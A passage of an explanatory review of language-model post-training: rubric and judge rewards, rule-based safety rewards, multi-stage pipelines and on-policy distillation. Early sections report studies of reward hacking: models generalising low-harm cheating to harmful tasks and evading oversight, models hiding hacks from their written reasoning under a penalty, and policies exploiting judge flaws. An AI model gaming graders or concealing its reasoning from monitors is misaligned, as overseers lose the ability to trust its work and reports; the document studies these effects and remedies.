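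A separate experiment, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on examples of cheating that did little harm. The rate of successful cheating on tasks where it would cause serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight also raised the rate of cheating from 23% to 50% on tasks where the models had to evade oversight to succeed. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which makes it easier for cheating to carry over between them, and the models learned by imitation instead of reinforcement learning.

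Comparisons between existing models give weaker evidence. *why do models task game* reports that models that cheat more on agent tasks also tend to invent answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. The correlation could reflect a general tendency or differences in what each developer cares about.

RLVR does not always change what a model aims for. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking, in which a model comes to care more about whatever produces its reward than about the task. They use invented documents to teach the model that its grader likes one thing and that users or the law favour another, then observe whose preference it follows. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect the original study reported. This is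 weak evidence about the Anthropic result, because a model can cheat out of habit without caring about its grader.

### Penalising the mention of shortcuts

Models that reason in writing often mention a shortcut before they take it, so developers may want to penalise such passages. In a small Google training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the result in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

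During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more frequent. Anyone counting hacks from the reasoning alone would have concluded that hacking was declining when it was increasing. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions.

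## Grading open-ended answers with rubrics and written rules

No exact check can decide whether medical advice is helpful or whether a refusal sounds judgmental. To use reinforcement learning on such tasks without fitting a reward model to comparisons, developers write down what a good answer should contain and have a language model check each point. This list is called a rubric, and the model that applies it is called the judge. Rubrics can also supplement an exact check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning steps.

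### A rubric as a reward

The standard formula comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each prompt has its own criteria, and criterion j has a weight w_j. The judge sets c_j to 1 if the response meets the criterion and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted average:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which have a weight of 0.9, describe likely mistakes but are worded positively, so a response earns the credit by avoiding the mistake. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula reduces to ordinary RLVR.

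Here is a shortened version of one of their rubrics. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
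|---|---|---|---|
| recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 (essential) | met | not met |
| explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 (important) | not met | met |
| says that the blood values indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 (optional) | not met | met |
| mentions the risks of correcting too fast | 0.9 (pitfall) | met | met |

The weights add up to 2.9. Response A earns (1.0 + 0.9)/2.9, or 0.66, and response B earns (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9)/2.9, which is also 0.66. GRPO would therefore reinforce both equally, although B gets the dose wrong.

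The developer can instead give the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single score from 1 to 10. The judge can then treat the wrong dose as decisive, but the developer can no longer see how each criterion affected the score. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall with the single score.

### What the rubric adds to the judge

To write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, Gunjal and colleagues gave OpenAI models the reference answers. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. One of their tests was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In a smaller experiment, they trained on 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

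| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| judge's overall score, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| judge's overall score, with the reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added about eight points, as did giving it a rubric written without the reference. A rubric based on the reference added twelve, so much of the benefit comes from the expert knowledge in the reference, which someone has to supply. The rubric's finer details mattered less. In a separate test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. But a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

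In the main experiments, the best rubric method beat the judge's plain overall score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and that test, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have done well on both. The relative gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that doesn't have this problem.

Rubrics helped weak judges most. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was the judge, adding a rubric raised the trained policy's score by 4.7 points, almost to the level reached with larger judges.

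### Checklists that label preference pairs

A rubric can also supply the labels for a preference loss. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model turned each of 130,000 user instructions into a list of yes-or-no questions. It first identified possible failures from smaller models' answers, which varied in quality. The 72-billion-parameter model then scored two responses from the policy on every question, from 0 to 100. For exact requirements, such as including a certain word, it also wrote a small program, whose result counted as much as its own score. The response with the higher weighted average became the preferred response. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was then trained with DPO on the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one question.

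The experiment compared these labels with those from Skywork, a leading reward model, and from the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist:

| Test | Before | Skywork labels | Judge alone | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions followed, strict marking) | 79.9 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 80.3 |
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (every constraint met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
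| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | 36.2 | 41.5 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The checklist was the only source of labels that improved scores on every test. But its advantage was in following detailed instructions, and the reward model did better on the two tests of general chat, so the results don't fully support the paper's title.

The judge alone made some surprising mistakes, such as giving 100 to both a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and gibberish in several languages. With the checklist, it scored them 95 and 0. The checklist scores were still less accurate than Skywork's on RewardBench, which tests how well a scorer predicts which response is better, and the gap was largest on safety (71.4% against 93.0%). As with the implicit rewards discussed earlier, ranking accuracy poorly predicted the quality of the trained model.

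Grading took 92 hours on eight processors because the judge scored each question 25 times to reduce noise, while the DPO training took about three hours. Scoring each question five times cut the grading time to 40 hours and kept most of the gains. In early runs, the policy learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. A new item on every checklist, which required a direct and relevant response, was meant to stop this.

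### Written rules for safety

Safety training has to prevent harmful answers without making the model refuse harmless requests. Human comparisons convey this boundary poorly. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for messages about self-harm, some of OpenAI's annotators preferred responses that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting such a preference can mean collecting the data again.

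Their method breaks the safety policy down into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response judges the user". A grader model estimates the probability φ_i that each statement is true. The total reward is

R = R_rm + Σ w_i φ_i

where R_rm comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The written policy determines which responses should rank above others, and a fitting step finds about 20 weights that reproduce this ranking with a margin of at least 1. For example, if the reward model gives a harmful answer 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5, the rules have to add at least 2.5 more to the refusal than to the answer.

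Models wrote all the responses for this step. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions. They then compared three versions of a large model in a human evaluation:

| Training data | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
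| helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 combines the first two columns and is high only when both are high. It treats the two kinds of failure as equally bad, though a developer may consider one worse. On a harder set of unsafe requests from real users, 96.0% of the rule-trained model's responses were safe, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on human comparisons. The quality of the grader also matters. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%.

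Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, also starts from written principles but still uses a learned reward model. An AI model compares responses according to principles such as choosing the less harmful one, and developers fit the reward model to its choices. Mu and colleagues argue that such broad principles leave too much to the AI's discretion, and that detail can get lost when rules pass through a comparison dataset. For example, the model from their own first attempt, which used human comparisons, refused every harmless request in the test because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals.

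Deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2024, teaches a model the text of its safety policies. A model first answers prompts that include the relevant safety rules and reasons about them in writing. A judge that also has the rules selects the best examples. The model is then trained on these examples with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with the rules removed from the prompts so that it has to learn to recall them. In the reinforcement learning stage, the judge scores new answers against the rules but does not see the written reasoning, to avoid teaching the model to disguise its reasoning. Some problems remain, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to their base models.

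### Rewards from the probability of a reference answer

Gupta and Joshi describe two methods that can train a model without a judge if a reference answer exists. In VeriFree, the policy writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the reference answer. This equals the average reward that sampled answers would earn from an exact-match check.

One unlikely token can make the probability of a whole reference answer tiny. Suppose the answer has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.9 and one with 0.1. The probability of the whole answer is only 0.04. The second method, RLPR, averages the token probabilities instead, which gives 0.82. On general questions, a right response got a higher RLPR reward than a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model verifier and 61% for a rule-based one.

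These rewards still give too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference answer. They also require a single answer that can represent all good ones, and a request for advice or a story has no such answer.

### When the judge is wrong

A rubric reward can fail because the judge marks a criterion incorrectly or because the rubric omits something important. For example, a response to the bicarbonate question might say only "start with a small dose", and the judge might wrongly accept this as an explanation of partial correction. If a response meets all four criteria but also recommends a dangerous second drug, even a perfect judge would give it the full reward, because no criterion covers other drugs.

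Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same responses. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

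| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, wrong acceptances made up only 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on medical criteria and 20% on science, so its initial accuracy gave little indication that models would learn to exploit it. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the judge in much the same way.

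The judges wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally common. They accepted part of a requirement, such as one of two facts, credited a point that the response only implied, or credited a statement that was merely on the same topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

The panel is also an imperfect standard. Its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but they may share mistakes. A study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that nine frontier judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Counting only unanimous rejections makes the measured error rates conservative.

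Gupta and Joshi describe other judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon, and a training run in which 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Judges that reason before grading are harder to exploit, but in one study, policies trained against them learned to write text that also got undeservedly high scores from the stronger judge used to measure true quality.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases to find out which flaws a policy discovers first. They added a bonus of 0.5 for a feature such as certain words or self-praise, and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on instruction-following or medical tasks. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

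The model exploited a flaw sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. On the instruction-following task, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and its exploitation didn't begin until step 478. The damage could still be severe. In the medical experiment, the self-praise bonus lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

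### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against the untrained model. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they were not.

They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The panel preferred the untrained model even though its answers were shorter, so a bias towards long answers can't explain the preference.

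The way the rubrics were weighted may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things a response should contain, such as facts, disclaimers or formatting, and less than 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of the first kind of criterion that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. Responses also became longer and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and testing the explanation would require training with differently weighted rubrics.

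A stronger judge still helped, cutting the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science. But omissions in rubrics affect tests as well as training. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics also put 76% of their weight on things to include. Higher HealthBench scores, including those in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, are therefore weak evidence that the answers got better overall.

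### Remedies

Rubric dropout is meant to stop the policy from relying on any one criterion. At each step, it removes a random share of the rubric's criteria before calculating the reward. All responses to a prompt are graded with the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable.

In the bicarbonate example, dropping the explanation of partial correction gives response A a score of 0.86 and response B 0.55. Dropping the dose criterion instead gives A 0.47 and B the full 1.0. Over many steps, the method only rescales the expected advantage and adds noise, so it doesn't correct a badly weighted rubric. The noise is greatest for responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

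Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model on HealthBench-Hard or on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table gives the best score in 600 steps and the average over the last 200:

| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
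|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the model trained with 50% dropout lost 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 without dropout. Stopping training at the peak would have worked better than either. But finding the peak requires a stronger judge, and Claude Sonnet cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

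Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward a tidy structure, dropping each independently half the time removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes all three half the time, and this version scored higher in both subjects. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses lowered scores, with a late medical average of 27.0, possibly because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

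Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training that takes less compute. They sample answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely those answers are without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. Since that score comes from the rubric, the gap is unlikely to reveal what the rubric leaves out.

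Another approach changes the rubric during training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives it half the total weight, with the older ones sharing the rest. A frozen copy of the starting model compares the responses in pairs, and each response's reward is its win rate. On a fiction-writing test, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way beat its starting version 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for ordinary rubric training, and it was still improving after 1,000 steps. People preferred its stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time, which is stronger evidence than most results in this area because it doesn't rely on another model's judgment. On a second writing test, however, the two training methods scored almost the same (80.9 and 80.3).

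A separate overall score could catch problems that no criterion covers. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) average a rubric score, an overall score and, for prompts with exact constraints, the results of a program. Training on this reward raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average over five benchmarks from 51.4 to 60.1. They didn't test whether it prevents the kind of decline Mahmoud and colleagues found. They cite 2026 technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large developers also use rubrics, model judges and programs as rewards.

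### Whether a judge is a learned reward under another name

Like a reward model, a judge is a neural network that turns a response into a number, and its weaknesses come from its training data. Most judge models were trained on human preferences, so people's comparisons still influence the reward indirectly. Some methods also fit part of the reward to comparisons, as Mu and colleagues did with their rule weights. In the dropout experiments, optimisation kept raising the training judge's score while the stronger judge's score peaked and fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models.

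The case for treating judges differently from reward models is that a reward model has to infer its standard from people's choices, whereas a rubric states it in words that a doctor or a safety team can read, dispute and change without collecting new comparisons. Developers can also trace a judge's errors to particular criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with more than 53,000 wrongly awarded credits, but they can't do this with a single reward-model score. A judge can score as well as a reward model, too. Using a rubric, an overall score and programs, Weng and colleagues' untuned judge reached 85.1% on RewardBench v2, slightly above the 84.1% of a leading trained reward model.

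A policy can exploit a judge even if nobody fitted that judge to comparisons, so rubric training needs the same precautions against over-optimisation as RLHF, above all an independent measure of quality and a willingness to stop early. Rubrics do make the reward easier to maintain and correct, because the standard is written down. This advantage is smaller when the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one overall score, which was the version that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues.

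## How the methods are combined in practice

In the recipes that Lambert and Timbers survey, developers mostly use preference losses, verifiers and reward models as stages of one pipeline, each for a different purpose. Until 2025, developers usually ran the stages one after another on a single model. Several now train a separate model for each skill and then merge the models.

### Llama 3 and Tülu 3

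Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) with PPO and two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. For Llama 3 (July 2024), it kept a reward model but dropped reinforcement learning. According to Lambert and Timbers, in each of six rounds Meta trained a reward model, sampled several responses to each prompt, fine-tuned on the responses that the reward model scored highest, and then ran DPO. Each round started from the best models of the previous one.

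Using a reward model only to filter samples gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Choosing among a few responses, as in best-of-n sampling, limits how much the KL divergence can rise in one round. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, although drift can also add up over six rounds of filtering.

Tülu 3 (November 2024) applied SFT, DPO and RLVR only once each, in that order. SFT taught the model to follow instructions, DPO improved its answers using judged pairs of responses, and RLVR trained it on tasks whose answers a program could check. RLVR barely changed the average score, so most of the general improvement must have come from SFT and DPO.

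### The order of stages in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 (December 2025) follows the same sequence, and its developers tested whether DPO is still worth running when RLVR comes afterwards. They took a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had been through SFT and gave it 1,000 steps of RLVR, with and without a round of DPO on delta-learning pairs first. *Olmo 3* gives these scores:

| Training | Average of 10 tests | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
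|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 45.8 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT + DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT + RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT + DPO + RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

RLVR ended 2.2 points higher when it started from the DPO model. DPO helped most with mathematics and code but slightly weakened instruction-following, which RLVR then raised above its level before DPO. Each row comes from a single run, so the average is more informative than any one column.

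The Olmo team compared RLVR starting from a DPO model with RLVR starting from an SFT model. The DPO model kept its lead on tests that RLVR did not improve, such as AlpacaEval. The two models reached about the same score on tests that RLVR targeted directly, such as a set of mathematics problems called Omega. On AIME 2025, where the DPO model had little room left to improve, the SFT model nearly caught up.

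The team also measured how many AIME problems each model solved within 32 attempts. The DPO model solved more, even though its outputs had lower entropy. If RLVR mostly makes occasional successes reliable, as Yue and colleagues found, then a model that can occasionally solve more problems is a better starting point.

For each run, the team had removed problems that its starting model already solved more than 62.5% of the time, so the two runs used different training sets. This does not explain the difference between the runs, because giving the SFT model the DPO model's set changed the results little.

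Olmo 3's last training stage used rewards from both programs and a language model. About a fifth of the 105,000 prompts were general chat, for which Qwen3-32B scored each response from 0 to 1. Training only on checkable instructions raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, while training on the full mixture kept both high. Training rewards in each subject were lower with the mixture than in single-subject runs, but test scores were not. The team suggests that mixing subjects reduces over-optimisation, although a mixed run also spends fewer steps on each subject.

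### Where reward models remain

DeepSeek trained R1 with rule-based rewards for reasoning and learned reward models for everything else. After a first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled from the model, kept correct solutions and built an SFT dataset of about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning. It then ran a second round of reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general requests, using the reward models only near the end.

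*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-V3, not people, chose between the responses used to train R1's helpfulness model. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the two responses in random order. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses. It trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model also scored the reasoning.

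NVIDIA still uses RLHF for chat. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on its largest open model, observes that more capable policies increasingly exploit the reward model, especially a smaller one. NVIDIA therefore built the reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself. The reward model reasons in writing before it scores a pair of responses. It can also follow written principles, which developers can edit to change what it rewards without retraining it.

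For its next generation of models, DeepSeek dropped reward models that output a single number and instead had the policy judge responses against rubrics, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Reinforcement learning trained the policy to judge responses as well as write them. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human annotations and gives robust scores. But a policy that judges itself can reward its own mistakes, as in the earlier self-rewarding example.

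### Separate specialists, one student

In January 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced a different way to combine the stages, which its developers call multi-teacher on-policy distillation. In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the probabilities that another (the teacher) gives to each token. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a general model on example responses.
2. Train a specialist for each subject, such as mathematics, coding or web search, with rewards suited to that subject.
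3. Have the general model, now the student, write a response to a prompt.
4. Ask the specialist for that subject how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens.
5. Make the tokens that the specialist favours more likely and the others less likely, then repeat with new responses.

The advantage of each token is

A_t = log π_teacher(y_t) − log π_student(y_t)

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the preceding tokens. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is +0.59. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.61. Unlike in GRPO, each token gets its own advantage, and a single response is enough. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the method as a one-line change to GRPO.

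Averaged over the student's own responses, this pushes the student to minimise its KL divergence from the teacher. For any reference model,

−KL(π ‖ π_teacher) = E[ log(π_teacher(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The right-hand side is the RLHF objective with β = 1 and the teacher's log-ratio as the reward. That log-ratio is also DPO's implicit reward, apart from the factor β. The student therefore trains on a reward computed from the specialist's probabilities. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar reason for leaving verifier rewards out of this stage. By the same logic, a specialist that learned to exploit its verifier can pass the exploit on to the student.

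### Why developers split the work

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says the main reason to train specialists separately is a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. NVIDIA adds that as the number of tasks grows, each one gets fewer examples in every batch. Lambert and Timbers point out that separate teams can also build specialists at the same time.

DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten teachers. DeepSeek entirely replaced its earlier final stage, reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, with distillation. NVIDIA kept a mixed RLVR stage and then ran two rounds of distillation, training some new specialists from the first round's student. Smaller developers have also used this approach, with seven specialists in *Motif 3* (2026), twelve in Solar Open 2 and four in *Micius-Flash* (2026).

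The main post-training stages of MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra are SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation, not DPO. NVIDIA trained Nemotron's specialist models by different methods, using SFT for search, RLHF for chat, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning against hidden tests for software. To stop the software specialist from copying known fixes, NVIDIA deleted later versions of the code from each task and blocked downloads from GitHub.

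### What distillation transfers

NVIDIA's scores show how much of each specialist's skill reached the student:

| Test | After SFT | After RLVR | After distillation | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| OmniScience (avoiding invented answers) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
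| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The student surpassed the specialist on Terminal Bench but closed only 17% of the gap on Humanity's Last Exam. NVIDIA attributes the remaining gap to this specialist having learned from a large set of solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the student had never seen. The student rarely wrote that kind of reasoning, so the specialist had little of it to reinforce. RLVR has the same difficulty with problems that a model almost never solves.

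A short round of SFT on the specialist's data beforehand can help. The student scored 46.7 on GDPval, a test of office work, with this warm-up and 35.3 without it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the warm-up added only 0.4 points. NVIDIA did not report scores for the warm-up alone, so some of the GDPval gain may come directly from the extra SFT.

Xiaomi's student matched or beat the best teacher on 8 of 12 tests but remained 6.3 points behind on BrowseComp. For subjects without a specialist, Xiaomi used the student's own starting version as the teacher, which amounts to an ordinary KL penalty. The creative writing score on Arena-Hard still fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

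Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. Comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities for only the token that the student wrote takes little compute, but DeepSeek found that it makes the gradient noisy and often destabilises training. DeepSeek therefore compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. NVIDIA tried this and got worse results on some agent tasks. It suspects that a teacher's probabilities become unreliable on text that the teacher would not have written. The two companies used different models and tasks, so their results don't show which approach is better in general.

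It is also unclear how much the student's own sampling matters. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on fixed data did equally well and merging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains. But *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that weight merging is less reliable on large language models, and uses it only to create a starting point for distillation.

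*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined, so more distillation is not always better. NVIDIA ran the distillation stage for Super but not for Lightning.

### Recipes without this kind of distillation

Lambert and Timbers describe three other 2026 recipes that stay closer to R1's. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft trained three specialists with reinforcement learning, combined them through SFT on their written solutions, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5 went from SFT on text to reinforcement learning on text and images together. GLM-5 was trained on reasoning, agent tasks and general ability in three successive rounds of reinforcement learning, with distillation between stages to carry skills forward.

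### What each stage costs

The stages differ in which models they keep in memory, how much text they generate and what labels they need:

| Stage | Models involved | Text generated during training | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | policy | none | example responses |
| DPO | policy and reference model | none | preference pairs |
| RLHF with PPO | policy, reference model, reward model and value network | new responses in every round | comparisons for the reward model |
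| RLVR with GRPO | policy, sometimes a reference model or judge | several responses per prompt | answer keys, tests or rubrics |
| On-policy distillation | student and teachers | as little as one response per prompt | none beyond those used to train the teachers |

*Olmo 3* gives unusually detailed compute figures for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, and pretraining took 47 of those days. For SFT, the team tried four learning rates, each on 256 processors for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 processor-hours. Each DPO run used 64 processors, and trying all the learning rates took about 18 hours, so a single run needed at most about 1,150 processor-hours.

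Reinforcement learning took about five days on 224 processors, or 27,000 processor-hours. The team later continued the best run for another 21 days, which took 113,000 more processor-hours and cost about $226,000 at the report's price of $2 per processor-hour. The extension raised the score on IFBench, a test of following unfamiliar instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1.

Most of the compute for reinforcement learning goes to generating text. Twenty of the 28 machines generated responses, and the eight that updated the policy spent three quarters of their time waiting. Rewriting the software cut the 7-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning run from about 15 days to 6.

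Distillation needs fewer samples per update. NVIDIA used 1,024 responses in each distillation batch, one per prompt, compared with 8,192 in RLVR, and found no benefit from sampling more per prompt. But the distillation responses could be up to three times as long, and the comparison doesn't include training the more than ten specialist models.

Memory is the harder problem for distillation because each teacher can be as large as the student. DeepSeek keeps the teachers in shared storage and loads them when needed. At every position, it stores the output of the teacher's last layer (7,168 numbers in V4-Pro) and later recomputes the scores for about 128,000 possible tokens, rather than storing all those scores. Solar Open 2's developers keep twelve teachers in ordinary memory and swap them onto the graphics processors at each step.

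Labelling has become cheaper mainly because models now do much of it. InstructGPT relied on contractors' rankings, while R1's preference pairs were labelled by DeepSeek-V3 and many of Olmo 3's were labelled using a rule based on model size. For its general reasoning specialist, NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V4-Pro solve mathematics problems and another model check the answers, producing about 545,000 examples. People still have to write the problems, tests and principles, and mistakes in a model's labels can pass into every model trained on them.

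### What closed laboratories disclose

Almost all of this detail comes from developers that release their models' weights. Lambert and Timbers describe closed recipes in only one line, as using many stages of RLHF in 2024. OpenAI described InstructGPT's pipeline down to the number of prompts in each step, but it has not published how it trained GPT-5. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the strongest closed models use DPO, how much of their reward comes from programs, or whether their developers merge specialists in the same way.
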